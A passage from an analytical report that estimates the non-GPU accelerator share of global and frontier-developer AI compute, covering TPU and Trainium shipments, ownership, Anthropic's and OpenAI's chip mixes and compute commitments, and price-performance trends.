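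Most of the rise in 2025 came in the first half of the year. TPUs went from 19% of the two companies' deliveries in the last quarter of 2024 to 25% in the second quarter of 2025, as Google moved production to the v6e. Their share stayed at 25% in the third quarter because Nvidia was increasing its Blackwell shipments almost as fast.

### From flow to stock

The share of the stock follows the share of deliveries with a delay. Suppose the stock grows by a factor g in a year. For every unit of old stock, g − 1 units of new chips arrive. If non-GPU chips are a share s of the old stock and x of the new chips, then:

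new stock share = (s + x(g − 1)) ÷ g

With g = 3.3, s = 25% and x = 40%, the new share is 35%. Each year, the stock share moves a fraction (g − 1)/g of the way towards the flow share. At g = 3.3 that is 70% of the way, so when the stock grows this fast, what companies bought earlier soon has little effect on the share.

The figure of 3.3 is Epoch AI's estimate of annual growth since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7–4.1. Strictly, it is a growth rate for the flow, because Epoch AI fitted it to the compute sold each quarter. Stock and flow grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth. More recent figures are lower. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, in a comparison published in November 2026. At that rate, starting from 28%:

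- a flow share of 20% gives a stock share of 23% a year later
- 30% gives 29%
- 40% gives 35%
- 50% gives 42%

The formula does not account for retired chips. Neither does Epoch AI, which considers their effect small while the stock of chips is growing this fast. Retirements would affect the share only if one type of chip left service sooner than the other.

### Did the flow share rise in 2026?

Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from about 1 million H100e in February–April 2026 to 2 million in May–July. Whether the non-GPU share rose depends on Nvidia's deliveries in the same months, for which no comparable count has been published. The trend in total deliveries is a rough substitute. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2026 totals in this table are the deliveries of a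 year earlier multiplied by 2.5.

| Period | TPUs (million H100e) | All tracked chips (million H100e) | TPU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 19% |
| May–July 2025 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 21% |
| February–April 2026 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 15% |
| May–July 2026 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 25% |

Subtracting TPUs and an allowance of about 0.8 million H100e for AMD, Trainium and Ascend implies that Nvidia delivered about 5 million H100e in each of the 2026 quarters. TPU deliveries rose sharply relative to Nvidia's when they doubled in May–July, but this mostly made up for a weak start to the year. Over the two quarters together, TPUs accounted for about 20% of deliveries, the same share as in the first half-year shown.

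The result is similar for all non-GPU chips. Assuming roughly 0.3 million H100e a quarter for Trainium and roughly 0.15 million for Ascend, the non-GPU share of deliveries was 22% in February–April and 31% in May–July. In the same periods a year earlier, it was 29% and 31%.

These results depend on how fast total deliveries grew. If deliveries had only doubled from a year earlier, TPUs would have made up 26% of them over the two quarters, a clear rise. If deliveries had tripled, the TPU share would have fallen to 17%. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The flow share may well have risen, but the evidence up to July doesn't establish it.

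The second half of the year looks better for TPUs. Broadcom expected its AI revenue to rise by 30% in August–October, which would mean about 2.6 million H100e of TPUs in that quarter if the product mix and prices stayed the same. With slightly more growth after that, TPU deliveries for calendar 2026 would reach about 8 million H100e. Adding 1.2 million for Trainium and 0.6 million for Ascend makes 9.8 million, or 30% of the 33 million that the 2.5-fold trend implies for all chips. The non-GPU share of the stock would then be about 29% at the end of 2026, hardly higher than a year before. That share of the stock would be 33% if total deliveries were 27 million, and 26% if they were 40 million.

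Nvidia is commonly said to supply about three-fifths of the world's AI compute, and in January 2026 Epoch AI put its share at "over 60%". The end-2025 figures here give Nvidia 66–67%, and about two points of that come from the later cut to the Trainium2 figures. If Nvidia's share fell to 60% by the end of 2026 and AMD still had 6%, the non-GPU share would be 34%. To reach that within a year, non-GPU accelerators would have to make up about 38% of the compute added. That may be possible, but it is more than the shipment figures so far support.

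### Who owns the non-GPU chips

Almost all non-GPU accelerators belong to Google, Amazon or Chinese companies. At the end of 2025, Google's TPUs made up two-thirds of the world's tracked non-GPU compute, Amazon's chips a fifth and Huawei's Ascend chips the rest. Excluding Google's compute, only 12% of the world's AI compute was non-GPU.

Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips by combining Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and the hyperscalers' capital spending. For 2025 it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. It credits all TPUs delivered up to that point to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon. Applying the revenue shares to Nvidia's deliveries gives approximate fleet sizes for the owners whose totals Epoch AI does not state in its text.

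| Owner, end of 2025 | All AI chips (million H100e) | Non-GPU chips (million H100e) | Non-GPU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 3.7 | about 75% |
| Microsoft | 3–3.5 | 0.1 or less | 3% or less |
| Meta | 2.3 | 0.2 or less | under 10% |
| Amazon | about 2.3 | 1.1 | about half |
| Oracle | about 0.9 | almost none | near zero |
| Chinese companies | about 1.1 | 0.7 | about 65% |

The limits for Microsoft and Meta are based on generous estimates of the compute from their own chips, Maia and MTIA. Amazon's figure of about half is less certain than Google's, because an error of two percentage points in Amazon's share of Nvidia's revenue would change the estimate of its GPU fleet by a fifth or more.

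Even Google still buys GPUs. By August 2024 it had ordered 400,000 GB200s from Nvidia for about $15 billion, though it and other buyers later cancelled or delayed some Blackwell orders. Its cloud customers want Nvidia hardware, and one industry analyst claims Google has also had to buy GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs. If so, the GPU share of Google's compute could fall once TPU supply improves.

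Starting in 2026, Google's sales of TPUs to other companies will make it harder to determine who owns the chips, but they won't change the world total.

### China

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of it was on Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2025, Huawei delivered Ascends equivalent to about 530,000 H100s, while Nvidia officially delivered about 80,000 H100 equivalents of the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. These figures compare peak arithmetic performance, and Epoch AI warns that Huawei's lead may not hold for real workloads.

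The non-GPU share of about 65% excludes smuggled GPUs and GPUs that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald and Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, and reports suggest they brought in at least tens of thousands more chips in 2025. If smuggled GPUs added a total of 200,000 H100e, the non-GPU share would be closer to 55%.

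More recently, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate China's share of world compute since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' share at 72%. These records indicate where chips ended up rather than who owns them, and they cover a different period, so the estimates need not match the ownership data. But if China has twice as much compute as the ownership data suggest and most of the difference is GPUs, the non-GPU share of its compute could be below 40%.

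Official sales could have a similar effect. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, mostly for China. Together they would provide as much peak compute as all the Ascends Huawei had delivered by then. If Chinese companies received all of them and nothing else changed, China's non-GPU share would fall from about 65% to about 40%, and the world share would fall by less than one percentage point.

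### Forecasts of TPU numbers

Analysts expect TPU shipments to grow quickly through 2028, but their forecasts differ widely. Duprey reports that the broker GF Securities forecasts 4.5 million TPUs for 2026 and 8.8 million for 2027, up from 2.85 million in 2025. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives 4.3 million for 2026, 10 million for 2027 and more than 35 million for 2028. It attributes these numbers to Google, but Google has not publicly committed to any such figures and they look like an analyst's forecast. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) gives less than half that number for 2028.

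The 2026 forecasts look high compared with the 2.7 million TPUs that Broadcom's revenue implies for its financial year, though the calendar year ends two months later, after further rapid growth.

Packaging capacity provides a rough check on the later forecasts. At 15–20 TPUs per CoWoS wafer, the GF forecast of 8.8 million TPUs would require 37,000–49,000 wafers a month. TSMC's total CoWoS capacity should reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so TPUs would take about 35–55% of it, compared with about a fifth in mid-2026. Fifteen million TPUs would require 63,000–83,000 wafers a month, and 35 million would require 146,000–194,000, which exceeds that total. TSMC will probably expand further by 2028, but Nvidia, AMD and Amazon will also want wafers, so the forecast of 35 million should carry little weight.

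Some evidence supports the 2027 forecast. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the research firm TrendForce that MediaTek's packaging allocation for TPUs could grow from 20,000 wafers to 150,000 by 2027, enough for 2.3–3 million chips. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's Hock Tan has talked about the company's AI business possibly doubling that year. If Broadcom's AI revenue doubled to $116 billion, with the same revenue split as in 2026 and TPU prices of $12,000–13,400, it would deliver about 5 million TPUs. Adding MediaTek's gives 7–8 million, a little below the GF figure. This estimate assumes that Broadcom meets its target, that MediaTek gets all 150,000 wafers and that little of Broadcom's revenue comes from complete racks.

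### Units are not compute

TechSpot compares Google's planned 15 million chips with an estimate by the Taiwanese broker Fubon that Nvidia supplied 8.2 million data centre GPUs in one year. This does not necessarily mean Google would be the larger supplier. Epoch AI's figures suggest Nvidia supplied only about 4.3 million GPUs in 2025, so Fubon may be counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell GPU separately.

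Each Rubin GPU provides 8.8 H100e, whereas the eighth-generation TPUs provide around 3, or up to 5 if the higher rating for the 8i is correct. At around 3 H100e each, the 8.8 million TPUs forecast for 2027 would provide about 27 million H100e. Nvidia could match that with about 3 million Rubins, fewer GPUs than it delivered in 2025.

According to CRN, Tan argues that the TPU 8i "is comparable, if not surpasses," Rubin. Its peak 8-bit arithmetic rate is only 29–58% of Rubin's, so Tan is presumably referring to inference performance, where memory and networking matter more. If Tan is right, the H100e will understate new TPUs' contribution to inference.

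The TPU share of compute will rise only if the number of TPUs grows a great deal. In the GF forecast, that number triples from 2025 to 2027, and because newer models are more powerful, TPU compute would grow roughly tenfold. Total compute delivered would grow about sixfold over the same two years if it continued to rise 2.5-fold a year. On those assumptions, TPUs would provide about 32% of the compute delivered in 2027, up from 21% in 2025.

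### Orders are not deliveries

Broadcom's order book suggests even faster growth, but most of it is for chips that have not been made yet. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* reports more than 5 gigawatts for OpenAI in the 2028 financial year, on top of the 15 gigawatts planned for Anthropic in 2027 and 2028. Another 3 gigawatts are planned for Meta, but MarketBeat's transcript of the June earnings call mentions an initial order for only 1 gigawatt, with deliveries from the second half of 2027.

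Broadcom and its financial partners aim to provide a total of more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That is roughly as much power capacity as the world's whole stock of AI chips needed at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in early 2026 that all the chips it tracked would draw just over 10 gigawatts, or about 20 with servers, cooling and other overheads.

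These orders are easy to count more than once. Tom's Hardware describes a commitment by Anthropic to 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, set out in a regulatory filing of 6 April 2026. On the June call, Tan spoke of an April agreement for "another five gigawatts", also from 2027, and in September the plan was 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. These figures probably overlap, and adding them all would give 23.5 gigawatts instead of the 15 in the September plan. Meta has also agreed to rent TPUs from Google, which could involve 500,000–800,000 chips by 2027 if early tests go well. Forecasts of TPU production already include the chips Google rents out, so adding Meta's would count them twice.

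Dollar commitments are an even less direct measure of chip numbers. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing showed about $400 billion of compute commitments tied to TPUs, according to Parekh. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the size of Broadcom's first financing round for Anthropic, that would pay for about 11 gigawatts. But the money may also cover years of rent, electricity and support, and the total gives little indication of when the chips will arrive.

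Component shortages and slow data center construction could delay new non-GPU accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a semiconductor supply chain under growing strain, with limited supplies of advanced logic, memory and packaging. Nvidia needs the same components, so a shortage would not necessarily change the non-GPU share, but it would if either Nvidia or the makers of non-GPU chips had reserved more capacity in advance. Chips also need buildings and electricity, and a gigawatt site takes much longer to build than the chips that go into it.

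### Nvidia's growth

Nvidia's growth is the biggest reason to doubt that the non-GPU share will rise quickly. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin, its largest jump in compute per chip, by the end of July 2026, so the 31% non-GPU share of May–July deliveries does not reflect that jump. Nvidia delivered an estimated 5 million H100e that quarter, equivalent to about 2 million Blackwells. If half of those had been Rubins instead, Nvidia would have delivered 11 million H100e, and the non-GPU share would have been 17%.

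Nvidia's data centre revenue grew by 22% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, led by customers other than the five largest cloud companies. Those customers own hardly any non-GPU chips. Google's sales of TPUs to other companies could eventually change that, though probably not much before 2027.

It seems plausible that non-GPU chips will make up 25% to 45% of the AI compute added in 2027. The low end would fit a quick switch to Rubin and delays to new TPUs. The high end would require Google, Broadcom and MediaTek to meet the more ambitious forecasts while Nvidia grew no faster than the overall trend. If the world's total AI compute grows 2.6-fold during the year, this range would take the non-GPU share of that total from 29% at the end of 2026 to 27–39% at the end of 2027.

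## The non-GPU share of frontier developers' compute and training runs

The companies that train the most capable models probably ran between 28% and 45% of their compute on non-GPU accelerators at the end of 2025. A middle estimate is 37%, compared with about 27% for all AI chips in use worldwide at the time. Google DeepMind and Anthropic accounted for nearly all of the developers' non-GPU compute. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the developer of the Grok models) used almost only GPUs.

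### Access, research and single training runs

These percentages describe the chips a developer has access to, whether it owns or rents them. The developer uses part of that compute for research and training and the rest for inference. It trains any one model on only some of the research and training chips.

The only thing outsiders can estimate with any confidence is how much compute a developer has access to. Satellite images show data centres, investors and journalists see cloud bills, and OpenAI has disclosed how much power its chips need. How a developer divides its chips between research and customers is an internal decision that can change from week to week.

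OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to serving customers.

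Even a known split of a developer's compute doesn't show which chips did which work. Suppose Anthropic spends two-thirds of its compute on research and training, and 46% of all its compute is Trainium. Trainium would supply 19% of the research and training compute if Anthropic served customers entirely on Trainium, and 69% if it served them entirely on other chips.

Final training runs are even harder to infer from a developer's total compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs.

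### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers. The last column combines these estimates with what is known about each company's chips and is not from Epoch AI.

| Developer | Million H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence | Non-GPU share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power disclosure | near zero |
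| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's fleet, and a guess at DeepMind's part | 75–100% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power | 46–100% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's fleet, and a guess at the lab's part | near zero |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company filings and satellite images | near zero |
| Total | 6.15 | – | – | 28–45% |

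The total is about 38% of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation, assuming chips take one quarter to install. It excludes leading Chinese developers, but all Chinese companies together owned only about 1.1 million H100e.

OpenAI's figure is among the firmer ones. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. An estimate based on that power gives 1.74 million H100e, and a separate calculation from its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million. To convert power to chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, which works out at roughly 890 H100e per megawatt. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200 GPU needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about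 1,210 H100e.

It is safe to assume that OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips. It began renting TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025 and then said it had no current plans to use them, as Parekh recounts. If it had 50,000 H100e of TPUs by the end of 2025, they would have made up 3% of its compute.

DeepMind's figure rests on much more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI thinks 69% of that, or 3.4 million, was installed. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's research and models use 35% of the cloud half, mainly for business customers of Gemini, and 57% of the other half. Together, that is 46% of installed compute, or 1.58 million H100e. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training and research alone at around 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, 46% looks low, because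 it also includes the compute used to serve Gemini's users.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute, a fifth of it in AMD GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier division, used about half of the compute that was running. Most of the rest ran recommendation systems. Epoch AI excludes Meta's MTIA chips, most of which also run recommendation systems.

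SpaceXAI is the easiest to count. By the end of 2025 its Colossus 1 site near Memphis had 200,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation and 30,000 Blackwells, and Colossus 2 had another 110,000 GB200s. Those equal 554,000 H100e. Smaller sites, rented chips and a one-in-three chance that part of a further cluster was already running bring the estimate to 635,000. (Epoch AI's launch announcement had 615,000.)

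Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI treat cloud partners' compute differently, which affects the combined share. The Anthropic estimate includes the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Claude, because Anthropic pays for it. The OpenAI estimate probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25%.

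### Anthropic's mix of chips

Anthropic is the only one of the five that uses large numbers of both GPUs and non-GPU chips. The estimate of its power comes from OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI gives the figure a wide range, 1.0–1.9 gigawatts, with a median of 1,377 megawatts. It then divides the power between Trainium2 and everything else, using the size of the Project Rainier data centres:

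- Trainium2: 1,377 MW × 52% × 754 H100e per MW × 1.01 ≈ 545,000 H100e
- Nvidia GPUs and TPUs: 1,377 MW × 48% × 977 H100e per MW ≈ 646,000 H100e

The total is 1.19 million H100e, and Trainium2 makes up 46% of it. Trainium2's efficiency of 754 H100e per megawatt comes from a rating of 0.66 H100e and an estimated 871 watts of computing equipment per chip. The 1.01 is the median of an adjustment for uncertainty about that efficiency. Nvidia GPUs and TPUs share one figure because their efficiencies are close, at about 945 and 1,009 H100e per megawatt.

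Trainium2's share of the power could plausibly be 35% to 70%, which would make its share of the compute 30% to 64%. Total compute is less sensitive to this assumption: raising the power share from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e.

The 545,000 H100e equal about 830,000 Trainium2s, fewer than the more than one million that Anthropic reported in April 2026. Both figures can be right, because Epoch AI estimates that the Rainier campus in Indiana grew by about 200,000 H100e, or 300,000 chips, in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic already had a million Trainium2s at the end of 2025 and the total power was the same, they made up 57% of its compute.

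Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, yet the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap. If Anthropic has less compute than the memo implies, the non-GPU share of the five developers combined would be lower, but Anthropic's own share would not.

The split of the other 646,000 H100e between TPUs and GPUs is unknown. Epoch AI says only that Anthropic rented significant numbers of both from Amazon and Google. Anthropic's non-GPU share was therefore at least 46% on the central figures, and would be 73% if TPUs made up half of the remaining H100e.

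### The share for all five together

The combined share depends mainly on that split and on how much of DeepMind's compute was on TPUs. TPUs made up about 75% of Google's whole fleet, which is a reasonable lower limit for the TPU share of DeepMind's compute.

| Case | DeepMind's compute on TPUs | Anthropic's other chips that are TPUs | Non-GPU share without SpaceXAI | With SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
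| Low | 75% | none | 31% | 28% |
| Middle | 90% | half | 42% | 37% |
| High | 100% | all | 50% | 45% |

Neither extreme is likely. In the low case, Anthropic uses no TPUs, but Anthropic (2026) lists TPUs among the chips on which it trains and runs Claude. In that case, DeepMind would also be using nearly half of Google's running GPUs, which Google buys largely because its cloud customers want them.

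The high case leaves too few TPUs for the rest of Google. About 2.6 million H100e of TPUs were running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind and Anthropic would have used 2.2 million of that. Search, advertising, YouTube and every other cloud customer would have shared the remaining 0.3–0.4 million, so most of Google's recommendation models would have had to run on GPUs.

Uncertainty about DeepMind's size affects the result about as much as the choice of case. With everything else as in the middle case, the share ranges from 32% at the bottom of DeepMind's interval to 44% at the top. Including Microsoft's chips for OpenAI's models, at Epoch AI's upper figure of 25%, would lower the middle estimate to 35%.

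If the 37% figure is right, about 21% of the compute outside these five developers was non-GPU. The difference is weak evidence of whether frontier work suits custom chips better. DeepMind belongs to the company that designs TPUs, and Amazon invested in Anthropic and built Project Rainier for it. OpenAI and SpaceXAI also train frontier models, but chose GPUs.

### What trained which model

Developers disclose much less about individual training runs. Some name the type and number of chips, others only the type, and many neither. Epoch AI notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. Nobody can therefore calculate the non-GPU share of recent frontier training runs, but the chips used for some runs are known.

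| Model | Training chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,000 H100s | 16,000 |
| Grok 2 (2024) | 20,000 H100s | 20,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 2,000 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025, never released) | 32,000 H100s | 32,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | TPU v5p, several groups of 8,960 | at least 8,300 |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 8,192 Ascends | about 2,600 |
| Claude models | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs | not disclosed |

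Gemini is the clearest evidence that developers can train a leading model without GPUs. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on groups of TPU v5ps in more than one data centre, and the figure in the table assumes only two groups. Google's marketing is less specific, because Google Cloud describes its "AI Hypercomputer" as the foundation for Gemini, and that name covers a range of infrastructure that includes Nvidia's GPUs as well as TPUs.

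Anthropic names the chip families it uses for Claude but does not say which of them trained which model. It uses its million Trainium2s "to train and serve Claude", which would be true even if nearly all of them served customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that assigns each job to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or AMD GPUs across several clouds. With such a system, Anthropic might train a single model on several types of chip. Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks, combines generating text with updating weights, and a developer can run the two on different chips.

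Huawei's Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, shows that Ascend chips can handle a large training run from start to finish. The table's figure of 2,600 H100e assumes the run used Ascend 910Bs. That is slightly more peak compute than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train V3 on Nvidia H800s, and a sixth of what Meta used for Llama 3. Huawei had a strong incentive to make its own chips work, so Pangu Ultra is weak evidence that other Chinese developers would choose Ascend for training.

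### Running capacity in 2026

Epoch AI has not published estimates for 2026, but known additions to Anthropic's compute suggest that its non-GPU share fell for part of the year. In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure cost. It attributed its operating loss for the quarter mainly to this spending and a large donation-related charge, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Rijo reports that the short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute Anthropic orders years ahead. He does not name the suppliers, but SpaceX is probably the main one.

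Google, another SpaceX customer, agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells totaling about 280,000 H100e. That is about $3,300 a month per H100e. At this price, $5.0 billion a quarter rents roughly 510,000 H100e. Adding this capacity and the growth in Indiana to the middle case lowers Anthropic's non-GPU share from 73% to 56%, before counting any new TPUs.

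According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. At the same price, that amount would rent about 940,000 H100e and lower the non-GPU share to 46%.

New TPUs, by contrast, raise Anthropic's non-GPU share. Broadcom delivered Ironwoods to Anthropic in high volume during the summer, and Epoch AI has identified debt to fund leases of more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A gigawatt can power 500,000 to a million Ironwoods, or 1.2–2.3 million H100e. If that full gigawatt were running by the end of December, Anthropic's non-GPU share would be 64–73%. The amount running is not public, so the plausible range for the end of 2026 is about 46% to 73%. Trainiums added since June would raise the share a little.

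The five developers' combined non-GPU share depends heavily on OpenAI. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple. That would add at least 3.5 million H100e, nearly all from GPUs. Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus implies another 1.5 million H100e at SpaceX by early 2027, shared between SpaceXAI and its tenants.

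To keep the non-GPU share at 37% against those 5 million H100e of GPUs, DeepMind and Anthropic would need about 3 million H100e of new TPUs and Trainiums, a third of the roughly 9 million that shipment trends imply for 2026. DeepMind alone uses nearly half of Google's compute, so the two developers may well have obtained that many. But Meta is buying GPUs too, and chips that arrive late in the year will not run until 2027.

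### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has contracted for far more compute than it runs today. In its amended filing of 2 November 2026, it reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The other amounts below come from Zinner and Parekh.

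| Supplier | Amount | Chips | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | TPUs | Five-year leases |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | TPUs and perhaps GPUs | Owed regardless of use |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Nvidia GPUs | Either side can cancel from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Presumably mostly Trainium | Owed regardless of use |
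| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | Presumably GPUs | Owed regardless of use, if Microsoft delivers |
| Google and others | $125–150 billion, 2028–2031 | TPUs | Estimate, not in Anthropic's table of obligations |

Parekh's total of about $400 billion for TPUs, or half of Anthropic's commitments, includes the estimate for 2028–2031, which depends on future prices and deliveries. It also includes everything Anthropic will pay Google Cloud, although the filing doesn't give the amount for TPUs. Without the estimate, and with the amended figure for Google, TPUs account for $161–283 billion, or 18–32% of the $895.4 billion. Some of the remainder pays for buildings and electricity that could serve any chip.

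The Broadcom amount also varies between reports. Forlini gives $125.2 billion for five-year leases, excluding interest. If these are the same leases, the $36 billion difference implies interest of around 10% a year, which is plausible for a young company borrowing against chips that lose value quickly.

Only a small part of this money pays for chips already in use. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion, 8% of the total, in the twelve months after September 2026. At the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). These leases begin between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic generally orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead and commits to buildings before it chooses the chips for them.

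Adding up announced deals can easily mislead about how much compute a developer has. 22V Research (2026) adds up Anthropic's deals and gets a total that rises from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. Even the starting figure is well above the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo, perhaps because 22V's figure includes cooling.

The contract terms also affect Anthropic's future mix of chips. Anthropic can leave its SpaceX agreements in 2027, when Broadcom is due to deliver 5 gigawatts of TPUs, but it can't easily leave its agreements with Google and Amazon. If demand for Claude fell short of expectations, Anthropic would probably give up rented GPUs first, and its non-GPU share would rise.

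### OpenAI and Oracle

OpenAI could change the combined share more than any other developer, because it has the most compute and almost none of it is non-GPU. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* cites one person familiar with the matter for the TPU plan and gives no price, quantity or date. Parekh reports that OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead the adaptation of its frontier models to TPUs, for both training and inference. The job ad makes the plan more credible but doesn't show how large it is. By contrast, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

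OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is further along. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing it in June 2026 and planned to use it for customer queries later in the year. Jalapeño is designed for inference, so it could substantially raise the non-GPU share of OpenAI's compute without changing how OpenAI trains its models. It might free some GPUs for training, which would make OpenAI's research even more dependent on Nvidia than its fleet as a whole.

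OpenAI (2025) said it aimed to complete its 10-gigawatt programme with Broadcom by the end of 2029. Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips, according to The Decoder. Under Epoch AI's definition, those chips would not count as OpenAI's compute if Microsoft used them to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

Oracle will offer TPUs from 2027. Parekh reports that it is buying both the 8t and the 8i to rent to large customers it shares with Google. Neither company has named those customers, but OpenAI is an obvious candidate because it already rents much of its compute from Oracle.

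## What a growing non-GPU share does to price-performance trends

Google and Amazon pay less than half as much per unit of peak compute as buyers of Nvidia's newest GPUs do. As custom chips make up a larger share of AI spending, the average dollar buys more compute, even if no chip has become faster or cheaper. This effect is smaller than chip prices suggest and can't continue indefinitely.

### The usual trend covers only GPUs

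Price-performance is computing capacity per dollar of hardware. Analysts usually measure its growth by plotting the price-performance of GPUs against their release dates and fitting a line. In an early study, Epoch AI found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (33% a year) across all the GPUs in its dataset, and every 2.07 years (40% a year) for those used in machine learning. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a later estimate close to the lower rate.

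Epoch AI compares leading data centre GPUs by taking the launch price of a complete Nvidia server, dividing it by the eight GPUs inside and adjusting for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses purchase prices and measures GPU performance in 32-bit arithmetic, although AI training now mostly uses numbers with fewer bits.

TPUs and Trainium don't fit into either series, because until recently nobody could buy them. The usual price-performance trend therefore leaves out more than a quarter of the world's AI compute. It also gives every GPU model equal weight, whether Nvidia sold ten thousand or four million.

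*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that performance gains have generally come with higher prices and energy use. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar spent on the newer chip therefore buys about 37 times as much performance.

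### An average over all chips sold

Aggregate price-performance is the total compute sold in a period divided by the total amount spent on it. It is also an average over chip types, weighted by spending:

A = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w is a type's share of spending and p is the H100e that a dollar buys on that type. A can rise because some p rises, which is improvement within a type, or because spending moves to a type with a higher p, which is the mix effect. An exact way to split the change between two years is:

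change in A = sum of (average w × change in p) + sum of (average p × change in w)

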